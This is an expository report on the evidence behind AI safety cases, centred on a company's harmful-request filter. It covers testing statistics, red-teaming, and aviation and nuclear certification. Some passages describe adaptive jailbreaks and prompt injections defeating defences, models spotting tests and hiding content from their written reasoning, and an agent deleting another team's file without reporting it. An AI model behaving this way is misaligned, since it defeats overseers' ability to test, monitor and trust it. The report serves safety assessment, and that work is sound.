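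A verifier's track record on one set of problems may not carry over to another. The unsound verifier SobolBox had only two answers marked wrong in the 2026 competition, but Kaulen and colleagues had listed 55 wrong answers a year earlier. Both the tool and the problems may have changed in between, so neither count is a usable error rate.

### What the company could say about its filter

For each known harmful request, smoothing could let the company claim with 99.9% confidence that no change shorter than 1.0 to the request's 30 numbers will get it past the vote. The company would then need to measure how far real rewordings move those numbers. If most rewordings move the request by 3 or 4, the certificate is correct but nearly irrelevant. Adding more noise could increase the certified distance, but too much would make harmful and harmless requests hard to tell apart.

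A conformal check could support a claim about requests that arrive at random from a fixed source. It might suit a part of the filter that no one is trying to defeat, such as the code that identifies a request's language.

To make a heuristic estimate, the company would first have to define the inputs exactly. It could have one language model write harmful requests and another judge them, then estimate how often such requests get through. If about 1 in 10,000 got through, the company wouldn't need heuristics, because it could generate 100,000 requests and count the ten or so failures. Heuristic estimates would be worth using only for much rarer failures, where the estimates are hardest to check.

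These estimates could still help testers decide what to test. If an estimated 1 in 500 requests about a particular poison get through, testers can check this within a few thousand attempts and use their count in the safety case instead of the estimate. That many attempts can't check an estimate of 1 in 100 million. Until these methods have a track record on trained networks, the company should investigate high estimates and give low ones almost no weight.

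## Red-teaming and other testing

The most direct way to find out whether harmful requests get past the company's filter is to send it some and count how many get through. In a statistical trial, testers try to match the mix of requests that real users will send. In red-teaming, people or programs search for failures as an attacker would. Both methods test the real filter, including its rounding errors, and need only people who can label examples, not a formal definition of "harmful". How much it shows to find no failures depends on where the requests came from and how hard the testers tried.

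### The rule of three

Suppose the filter lets through a share *p* of harmful requests, and the company tests it on *n* requests that come independently from the same source as real ones. The filter blocks each request with probability 1 − *p*, so it blocks all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean trial, the company can rule out any *p* so high that a clean trial would have had less than a 5% chance. The boundary is where

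(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, no failures in *n* tests gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. A company that claims a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to support the claim.

With one failure, the 3 becomes about 4.7 and the number of tests required rises to about 47,000. The trial in the filter's first safety case had one failure in 50,000 tests, which gives an upper bound of 0.95 in 10,000, just low enough to support the claim. A second failure would have raised the bound to 1.26 in 10,000.

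In Bayes' rule, *f* is at most 0.05, because a filter that lets through 1 in 10,000 would pass all 30,000 tests 5% of the time, and a worse filter would pass less often. A filter ten times better would pass 74% of the time. A trial with no failures therefore favours the better filter by about 15 to 1, which would raise a reviewer's confidence in the better filter from 50% to 94%.

A system with a low failure rate can still fail. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability. After any period without a failure, this observer should give even odds that the system will run for the same length of time again without failing. By the same formula, 30,000 clean tests give an even chance that the filter will block the next 30,000 harmful requests without a miss, but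 only a 3% chance that it will block the next million. The company's claim allows for 99 misses in that million, so a reviewer who worries about a single catastrophic answer would need far more evidence.

### One in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test an aircraft computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A computer that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.1 million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

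Some engineers hoped to shorten testing by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testing tends to remove the most frequent faults first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so clean tests from before the fix are weaker evidence about the repaired system. If the company retrains its filter after a failed trial, it should restart the count of 30,000.

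Testing the filter's claim is still practical. At ten requests a second, 30,000 tests take 50 minutes. Even a claim of one in a billion would take only three and a half days to test at 10,000 requests a second. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and agreed that cheaper computers had made very long tests feasible. They said the doubt was now whether the test equipment, and whatever judges the results, can be trusted. They also complained that people cite them for a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, that they never proposed. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for.

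The labels are the weak point in testing the filter. If a third of the 30,000 "harmful" test requests were in fact harmless, the company has only 20,000 real tests and a bound of 1.5 in 10,000. A test with three billion requests would be too large to label by hand.

### Attackers adapt

The rule of three also requires the tests to be independent. Suppose the company wrote 300 harmful requests and made 100 variations of each. If the filter treats all the variations of a request alike, the trial amounts to 300 tests, and the bound is 1 in 100.

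The assumption that is harder to justify is that the test requests represent what people will send later. Real attackers look at what the filter blocks and try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence and used the results to keep improving them.

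| What the defence does | Defences tested | How often adaptive attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or repeats instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| Runs a hidden check that attackers don't know about | 2 | 76% for one, rising to 95% once the attacker knew how it worked; attackers got past the other in every case |

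The benchmark's fixed attacks had achieved success rates as low as 1% against two of the defences in the first row. A developer could have cited that figure in a safety case in good faith.

The detectors are the defences most similar to the company's filter, since most of them are also small classifiers. But they look for hidden instructions rather than harmful requests, and the attack program had access to their confidence scores, which the company need not reveal. Nasr and colleagues also wanted to learn whether each defence could be broken at all, so they chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work and did not tightly limit computing power. Their percentages are therefore not forecasts of the share of harmful requests that would get through in service. They still think detectors are worth using to stop unsophisticated attacks.

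Even so, a few skilled attackers are enough to make the company's claim false. If 1 in 5,000 harmful requests comes from someone whose method works half the time, those requests alone produce a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If that person then publishes the method, the rate could rise a hundredfold in a week without any change to the filter. A clean trial of 30,000 requests supports a claim only about requests like those in the trial. For other requests, the company has to rely on red-teaming, and no formula turns a clean red-teaming result into a failure rate.

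### How hard the testers tried

If a weak team searches for failures and finds none, that is little evidence of safety, and it is hard for outsiders to judge a team's quality. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. A safety case based only on the automated search would have reported no problem in almost a third of those cases.

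The result of a red-team exercise depends on the testers' time as much as their skill. The British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release. Its experts needed minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules and several hours for a later generation, a roughly 40-fold increase. That is real progress, but every system they tested was still vulnerable. A one-hour exercise would have found the older model's vulnerability and could easily have missed the newer one's.

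The largest exercises are public competitions with prizes. The security company Gray Swan ran one with AISI over a month in 2025, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 harmful behaviours. According to Gray Swan (2025), 62,000 attempts succeeded, and the prizes came to $171,800, or less than $3 per success.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more recent figures, covering 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people on 26 models. About 2.8% of the attempts worked, but only 1,179 of the people ever succeeded. If a company had hired five of these participants at random, there would have been a 22% chance that none of the five had ever succeeded, in which case a report of no successful attacks could have been due more to the choice of testers than to the safety of the models.

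Attack success rates also varied widely between models. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, 11.4% of attempts succeeded against the weakest of 24 models and 0.3% against the strongest, GPT-6.1 Terra. Even 0.3% is high for a system that anyone can attack repeatedly. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would have a 74% chance of finding no failures, but 1,000 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from the ones that fail, so a persistent attacker may need fewer.

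### Models that suspect a test

Relying on a trial also means assuming that the system behaves the same way under test as in use. This is a safe assumption for most software, but it has become doubtful for large language models, which can often recognise a test from its contents.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that AISI found models sometimes behaving differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them. OpenAI has noticed the same tendency in its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

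Test awareness is an undercutting defeater, meaning that the test results may be accurate but no longer support a conclusion about deployment. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will pass those tests even if it would misbehave in real use. If it passes 10,000 tests but was suspicious in 96% of them, only the other 400 carry information about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 3 in 10,000 to 75 in 10,000. Even that bound may be too low, because the 400 tests that raised no suspicion are unlikely to be a fair sample of real use.

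This is the worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. AISI's 96% doesn't measure how often suspicion changed the outcome. Developers could check this by comparing the model's behaviour when it did and didn't mention a test. They could also measure how often it suspects a test during real work. If it is just as suspicious there, suspicion can't explain a difference between test and deployment. More realistic tests should also help, since inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal to the model that it is being tested.

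All of these remedies depend on the model writing its suspicions down. 凤凰网 reports that when AISI's researchers told recent models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning, the models did so better than earlier ones, but struggled to keep it up over very long texts. Nobody has shown how often models leave content out without being told to, but a reviewer can't assume that the model had no suspicion in the 4% of cases where it recorded none. The problem is probably growing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, found that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than expected.

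The company's small classifier cannot reason about whether it is being tested, so this defeater applies mainly to the model behind it. This is an advantage of a simple filter. If the company replaced the classifier with a large language model, the new filter might catch more harmful requests, but a clean trial would be harder to interpret.

### Forecasting from small tests

Developers test models on thousands of requests and then deploy them to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures in deployment from near misses in testing. A language model can give a different answer each time it receives the same request, so a request that it refused once may still have, say, a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They estimate it for every request in a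 test set, look at how the highest values grow as the set gets larger, and extend the trend to deployment scale.

They found that if *q* is the highest elicitation probability expected among *n* requests, −ln *q* shrinks by about the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. For example, suppose the most dangerous request in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 0.034% and the most dangerous in a thousand has 0.25%. Then −ln *q* has fallen from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases in *n* take it to 4.5 and then to about 3.4, so the most dangerous of 100,000 requests should get a harmful answer about 3.4% of the time. A developer who had sent each of the original thousand requests once would probably have seen no failures.

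Jones and colleagues mostly tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their misuse settings, including smaller test sets, 72% were within that range. Underestimates are the worse error for safety, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

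Forecasts accurate to within a factor of ten are good for predicting whether a problem will appear at scale, but too imprecise to settle a claim close to its limit. A forecast of 1 in 50,000 would be compatible with a true rate of 1 in 5,000, which is twice what the company allows. The experiments also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, using requests written by another AI model. The forecasts assume that test and deployment requests come from the same source, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their requests to the model. Their method corrects for the number of requests but doesn't solve the problem of adaptation that Nasr and colleagues found. Jones and colleagues suggest continually updating the forecast with live traffic, which would at least show when the source had changed.

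The company could adapt this idea. A classifier with fixed weights gives a request the same verdict every time, so each request's elicitation probability is either 0 or 1. But the classifier also scores each request, and the company could record how close the lowest-scoring blocked requests came to getting through. If 30,000 tests produce no failures, a reviewer should worry more if a dozen requests were barely blocked than if none were. Before using these scores to forecast a failure rate, the company would have to check on larger samples that the forecasts are accurate.

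### Comparing real systems

Testing works best for comparing how badly different systems do on the same tasks under the same conditions. One benchmark in Gray Swan's tracker measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

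OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, Faisal reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. No verifier or heuristic estimate could have produced this comparison, because nobody has a formal specification of cheating or a way to compute its frequency from the weights of models this large. Gray Swan only had to run the models and check whether they cheated. It also keeps the test items private so developers can't train on them.

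The ranking is more reliable than the individual numbers. A difference between 0.8% and 62.8% can't be luck. But the order of the top two could depend on a handful of runs. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, and with only 25 scenarios, a model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others. AISI also described its results in separate tests of cheating as lower bounds, because the AI monitor it used to read the records of what each model did may miss some cases.

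In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the view that cheating on ordinary tasks is a warning about more serious settings. This seems right for models that cheat often. Rarely cheating on a task like cleaning up files is much weaker evidence that a model will behave well in serious settings, because the model may have had little to gain from cheating or may have suspected a test.

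None of these scores comes near the company's target. On the tracker's test of safeguards against help with chemical weapons, a single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. Those attempts were all jailbreaks, so the rates would be lower for the full mix of harmful requests. Still, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is 140 times the company's limit.

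### When a clean red-team result deserves weight

Nasr and colleagues write that the most a red-teaming test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". That failure is stronger evidence of safety the more likely the testers were to find a flaw if one existed. This probability is 1 − *f*, and a company can do a lot to raise and measure it.

The developer should decide in advance how many testers to use, what experience they need, how many hours they will work and what they will be paid. Otherwise it can repeat the exercise until a round finds no problems and cite only that round. The safety case should report every round. If the developer patches the filter between rounds, new testers should try each version, because the old ones may have run out of ideas.

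Planted faults can show how good the testers are. The company could train copies of the filter that each let through one particular kind of harmful request, mix them with the real one, and not tell the testers which is which. If the testers find all of 20 planted faults, the rule of three puts their chance of missing a similar fault at no more than about 15%. A reviewer who started at even odds could then take a clean result on the real filter as raising the probability that it has no fault of that kind to at least 87%. If they find all of 60, that probability rises to 95%. These figures apply only to faults similar to the planted ones. Planted faults can be hard to find, as SoundnessBench shows with planted counterexamples that strong attacks missed, but they will still be faults that somebody thought of.

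Testers also need at least as much access as an attacker could get. In Nasr and colleagues' study, knowing how one defence worked raised the attack success rate against it from 76% to 95%. If the classifier's weights are public, or an employee could leak them, the testers should have the weights. Testers should also be able to start early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model shortly before release can't catch failures that arise during development or inside the company.

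Suppose 40 experienced people with access to the classifier's weights and scores spend 2,000 hours testing it, as agreed beforehand, and find all 60 planted faults and nothing else. A reviewer could reasonably accept that the classifier has no other faults of those kinds that a similar team would find in that time. This claim is much more useful than "red-teaming found no issues". But it only covers what such a team would find in 2,000 hours, and a popular chatbot may face more hours of attacks than that in a day, so the company also has to keep checking what gets through after launch.

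## How aviation and nuclear certification treat fallible tools and combined evidence

The company could have a verifier's certificate, a clean trial and a red-team report about the same filter, all from fallible sources. Aircraft and nuclear regulators have dealt with such combinations of evidence for decades. Aviation has detailed rules about what developers must show before they rely on a tool. Work on reactor protection systems has produced much of the theory about how strongly two pieces of evidence jointly support a claim.

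### Tool qualification

Developers of aircraft software normally follow DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA issued in December 2011. The American regulator, the FAA, describes it in *AC 20-115C* (2013) as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting its rules. In Europe, where the standard is called ED-12C, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives closely matching guidance in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the 71 objectives in DO-178C roughly correspond to claims backed by evidence in a safety case, though the standard isn't written as one.

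A companion document, DO-330, covers tools. If developers use a tool to drop, shorten or automate a required step and nobody verifies its output, they have to qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it is dependable. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes the aim of qualification from DO-178C, which is confidence "at least equivalent to that of the processes" the tool replaces.

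The evidence required depends on what a tool error could do and how serious a failure of the aircraft software would be. A failure of level A software could be catastrophic, and the consequences become milder towards level D. The table gives the tool qualification level (TQL) for each combination, with TQL-1 the strictest.

| What an error in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
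|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a fault into the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Hide a fault, when developers also cut other steps because of the tool's result | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Hide a fault, when the tool replaces only the check it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

According to Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, the testing required at the strictest levels approaches that for level A aircraft software itself.

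The same program can belong in either of the lower two rows. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that the division depends on the certification credit the developers claim. Suppose an analyser reports that no calculation in a program can overflow. If the developers use it only to replace a manual search for overflows, it belongs in the bottom row. If they also skip some robustness tests because of that report, it moves up a row. Readers therefore learn little from the statement that "the verifier is qualified" unless they know what it is qualified for.

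A tool needs no qualification if someone independently verifies its output, according to *FTP 1055*, a discussion paper from FAS, a user group of the American and European standards bodies. By this reasoning, an AI model that writes code or proofs can be arbitrarily unreliable, provided that an independent check covers everything it could get wrong. Assurance then depends on the checker. FAS also extends scrutiny to more of the trusted base, saying that the tools used to build or verify a TQL-1 to TQL-4 tool may also need qualifying if nobody verifies their output.

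Developers can also use one tool to check another. Frédéric Pothon discusses cases where they compare a code generator's output with that of a second, dissimilar generator. Depending on the arrangement, they might qualify the second generator, the comparison program, or both.

Qualification is seriously limited as evidence because it gives a level of rigour rather than an error rate. A reviewer who learns that a verifier is at TQL-5 still doesn't know its *f*, the chance that it answers "verified" when the property is false. Testing a tool against its requirements is also better at finding accidental errors than at finding the strange inputs that a program rewarded for passing might discover. Such testing would probably have missed most of the bugs in Lean's kernel. But qualification makes developers state what they are using a tool for and test it for that purpose, which would be an improvement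 on citing a verifier's place in a competition.

### The soundness rule in DO-333

Under DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, an analysis counts as formal only if it is sound. This rule appears in the proposed text, which Brown, Delseny and colleagues described in 2010 on behalf of the drafting group in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, and in the published wording quoted in AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*.

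Aviation applicants must show that their notation has a precise mathematical meaning, justify the soundness of each method, and describe and justify every assumption, including any about the target computer. The soundness rule applies to the method, while bugs in the program that carries it out fall under tool qualification, which treats confidence in the code as a matter of degree.

Developers need more than a sound proof. If they prove a property of the source code, they must show that it still holds after the source is translated into the code that the aircraft runs. Someone must also review whether the formal statement matches the written requirement or is stricter.

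Developers who use proofs instead of tests also need another way to find missing requirements. When developers rely on tests, they measure which parts of the code the tests exercise, and an unexercised part may reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down. A proof doesn't run the code, so it can't reveal missing requirements this way. Brown and colleagues describe substitutes, such as showing that the requirements specify an output for every input and looking for unintended connections between inputs and outputs. If developers can't show that the requirements are complete, they have to go back to measuring coverage with tests.

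Unsound methods can't replace tests as formal analysis, but developers may still use them. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) notes that the supplement applies only when formal results replace some testing. A team can run an unsound analyser, fix the errors it finds and then run all the usual tests. The team doesn't have to qualify the analyser if it isn't used to show compliance with any objective. A bounded check seems to satisfy the soundness rule if the developers claim nothing beyond its bound.

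This is close to the strict view of unsound evidence. The large exception is testing, which remains mandatory and is the primary way to verify the finished program, even though passing a set of tests is itself an unsound form of verification. The rule controls what may replace tests. That makes sense, since tests are dropped because a proof has covered every case, and an unsound method can't guarantee that coverage.

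Developers were slow to take up the supplement. Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, reported that five years after its adoption no certification project had acknowledged using it, and attributed this to a lack of agreement about how to apply it. Formal tools were another obstacle because they had rarely gone through qualification. NASA therefore commissioned a study, described in *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, that simulated the process for Kind 2, a model checker (a program that explores all possible behaviours of a design).

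Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, also investigated whether developers could qualify a separate proof checker instead of the model checker. The motive, as Kind 2's *Proof Certificates* explains, is that most model checkers, like neural network verifiers, give no evidence for a "yes" answer. Kind 2 therefore produces a certificate that a separate program can check. Lean's kernel has the same role, and its recent bugs show that the checker needs careful qualification too.

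### Applying the rule to a neural network

ForMuLA, a 2023 report by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, studied formal methods for machine learning. The conditions in DO-333 were written for conventional software, and the company's classifier would meet some of them much more easily than others.

The notation "*f*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every *x* in the box" is precise, and branch and bound is sound in theory. The assumptions about the target computer are harder to justify because of rounding. The company would also have to show that the box contains every wording covered by the requirement, which nobody can do for "all ways of asking for this poison". A complete list of requirements is even harder to produce, because people train a classifier when they can't write down the right output for every input.

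The rule also gives an awkward result for randomised smoothing. The method doesn't qualify as sound because it can certify something false, even though its error rate is proven to be at most 1 in 1,000 in the filter example. A branch-and-bound verifier does qualify, although its code may have bugs that raise its real error rate by an unknown amount. The rule does little harm for conventional software, where exhaustive proofs are often feasible, but it would exclude some of the few methods whose *f* has a known limit if it were applied unchanged to neural networks.

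### Two legs and two channels

In Britain, the case for software in a nuclear safety system has two legs. The first is an argument that the developers did high-quality work at every stage. The second is a set of independent confidence-building checks, in which people outside the development team examine and test the finished system. A careful process can still produce a faulty program, and the checks can miss a fault that a better process would have prevented.

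*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) cites a British defence standard that suggested a different division, with one leg based on logical proof and the other on statistical testing. Sometimes the legs differ only in who does the work. In the British nuclear industry, a system that fails during testing is unacceptable regardless of extra evidence, even if the statistics would still support the claimed failure rate.

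The Sizewell B power station in England also has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the primary system as about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was entirely correct, so it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor has to shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. These two systems, or channels, are separate pieces of equipment rather than separate arguments like legs, but they raise the same question of how much the second one adds.

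Multiplying the failure rates of two channels usually underestimates how often both fail, even if separate teams built them. Suppose 10% of harmful requests are hard to recognise, and each of two filters misses 1% of the hard ones and none of the others. Each filter then misses 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, so multiplying gives a joint miss rate of 1 in a million. But any harmful request that gets past the first filter is a hard one, and the second misses 1% of those. The actual joint rate is therefore 1 in 100,000, ten times the multiplied figure, even though neither filter influences the other.

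### When one channel may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying is justified. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that channel A fails on a randomly selected demand, and let *p*<sub>B</sub> be the probability that channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system survives if A works or if B is perfect, so

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>

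The inequality comes from the worst-case assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probabilities can be multiplied because imperfection is a property of B as a whole. If B fails on a particular demand, that demand is probably a hard one, so A is more likely to fail on it too. But if *p*<sub>A</sub> is already known, learning only that B has a flaw somewhere doesn't change the probability that A will fail on this demand.

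If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the bound is

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵

or 1 in 100,000. Testing can support the figure for A, and a proof, a simple design and clean tests can support the one for B. Using the formula requires that either channel can make the system safe on its own, that B is simple enough for perfection to be credible, and that the tests of A match real demands.

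In practice, assessors don't know the exact values of *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>, and the same mistake could make both of their estimates too low. For example, the developers may have misunderstood what the system has to do. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a probability *C* that something has defeated both channels at once:

P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>

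With *C* at 10⁻⁵, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would cut the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. British assessors often reject any claim below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, however good the evidence, because they always have some doubt about shared causes.

An Airbus A340 lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005 because the same flaw affected its fuel control and its fuel alarm. The computer controlling the fuel pumps was sending correct commands, but a fault stopped them from reaching the pumps, so two tanks ran dry while others had plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The aircraft used the same mistaken criterion for a healthy fuel computer when choosing which one to use and when deciding whether to ignore the alarm.

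Littlewood and Rushby also describe an alternative that doesn't assume the two estimates are independent, summed up as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that *p*<sub>A</sub> is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *p*<sub>B</sub> is, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*.

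The company could use the formula for the claim that no request reaches the model without going through the classifier. Channel A would be its ordinary routing code, and channel B would be a small, formally verified gate that refuses any request without a verdict attached. The formula doesn't help with the claim about harmful requests, because no text filter has a credible chance of being perfect at recognising harm. A second channel also adds false alarms, since either channel can block a harmless request.

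Attackers can also weaken the bound by finding a request that channel A mishandles and sending it every time. *p*<sub>A</sub> then rises to 1, and the bound becomes *p*<sub>B</sub>, the 1 in 100 chance that the gate is imperfect.

### How good news can lower confidence

Adding a second leg to an argument can make a reasonable person less confident in it, whereas adding a second channel can't make a missed shutdown more likely under Littlewood and Rushby's assumptions. Littlewood and Wright modelled a two-legged argument that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The testing leg relies on an oracle, which is whatever judges each test result right or wrong, and the verification leg relies on a specification. Littlewood and Wright assume that a faulty oracle never reports a failure and that every system passes verification against a faulty specification.

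Supporting a claim with two arguments instead of one often reduces the doubt about it. In one example, each argument alone leaves a 12% doubt, and the two together leave 4.5%. Treating the arguments as independent and multiplying their doubts would give 1.4%, which exaggerates the benefit.

In another example, the second leg makes things worse:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
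| Successful verification only | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

The assessor in this example thinks there is only about a 1% chance that the system is perfect. Verification will rarely succeed if the specification is right, because it is very good at catching imperfect systems, but it always succeeds if the specification is wrong. A success therefore makes the assessor suspect the specification, and the probability that it is wrong rises from 0.04% after the tests to 3.7% after the verification as well. This also weakens the evidence from testing, because the assessor believes that a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, which would make the 10,006 clean tests worthless as evidence.

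Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that real experts may not hold beliefs like these, especially the initial near-certainty that the specification is right. Their searches also found no case in which adding clean tests to a helpful verification result lowered confidence. But the reasoning is sound, and reviewers use it informally whenever a result seems too good to be true. In another example, 17,921 clean tests on their own reduce confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because the assessor begins to suspect that the oracle is missing failures.

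### What AI checkers share

Suppose the company runs two neural network verifiers, each with an *f* of 0.05, and both return "verified". If their errors were independent, the combined *f* would be 0.0025. But suppose both use the same library to calculate bounds, and a fifth of each verifier's false verifications come from bugs in that library. Both verifiers will make those errors together, so the combined *f* is at least 0.01, four times the figure for independent errors. Adding a third verifier that uses the library can't bring it below that. The company should compare what the verifiers depend on before it counts their agreement as extra evidence.

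Using two separately written checkers isn't enough if something is searching for inputs that defeat both. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed two proof checkers written in different languages by exploiting a different bug in each. Ordinary proofs might almost never trigger both bugs, but a file can be built to do so. For AI-written proofs, a checker with a credible chance of being perfect is therefore worth more than several that are merely reliable.

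A verifier and a red team can share a specification even if they share no code. Littlewood and Wright's model shows how much this can matter. In one version, the verifier makes no mistakes, the system passes 4,602 tests, and the specification had a 20% prior chance of being wrong. If the test oracle, which judges whether each test passed, is right whenever the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt about the claim is 0.022%. If the oracle and the specification are always wrong together, the doubt is 9.8%, more than 400 times as much, although the proof and the test results look the same in both cases.

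The company would be in the second position if the same AI judge decided which requests the filter must block and scored the red team's attempts. A request that the judge mislabeled as harmless would fall outside the proof, and if a tester got it past the filter, the judge wouldn't count it as a failure. To avoid this, the company could have people who haven't seen its definition of "harmful" label the red team's requests. Each disagreement between their labels and the judge's would point to either a borderline case or a mistake that both legs would otherwise have shared.

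## How AI safety cases weigh this evidence

Aviation standards specify the evidence a tool needs before developers can rely on it. The most capable AI systems have no such standard, as Steve Barrett, Philip Fox and colleagues point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, so each developer decides how much evidence is enough. The published templates and company reports rely mostly on testing, monitoring and expert judgement.

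### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into four kinds. Each kind needs different evidence and can fail in different ways.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Evidence it needs | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause a catastrophe | Tests in which people try hard to draw out dangerous abilities | Attackers get more out of the model than the testers did |
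| Control | The model could cause one, but safeguards prevent it | Determined attacks on the safeguards | Attackers find a method that the testers missed |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one but won't | Tests of what it does when it has the chance, and study of its internal workings | The model recognises the tests |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system safe | The advisers' record on questions people can check | The advisers are wrong about questions people can't check |

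The company's filter belongs in a control argument because the model behind it may well be capable of explaining how to make the poison. If the model lacked that capability, the company could make an inability argument instead and wouldn't need the filter for that poison.

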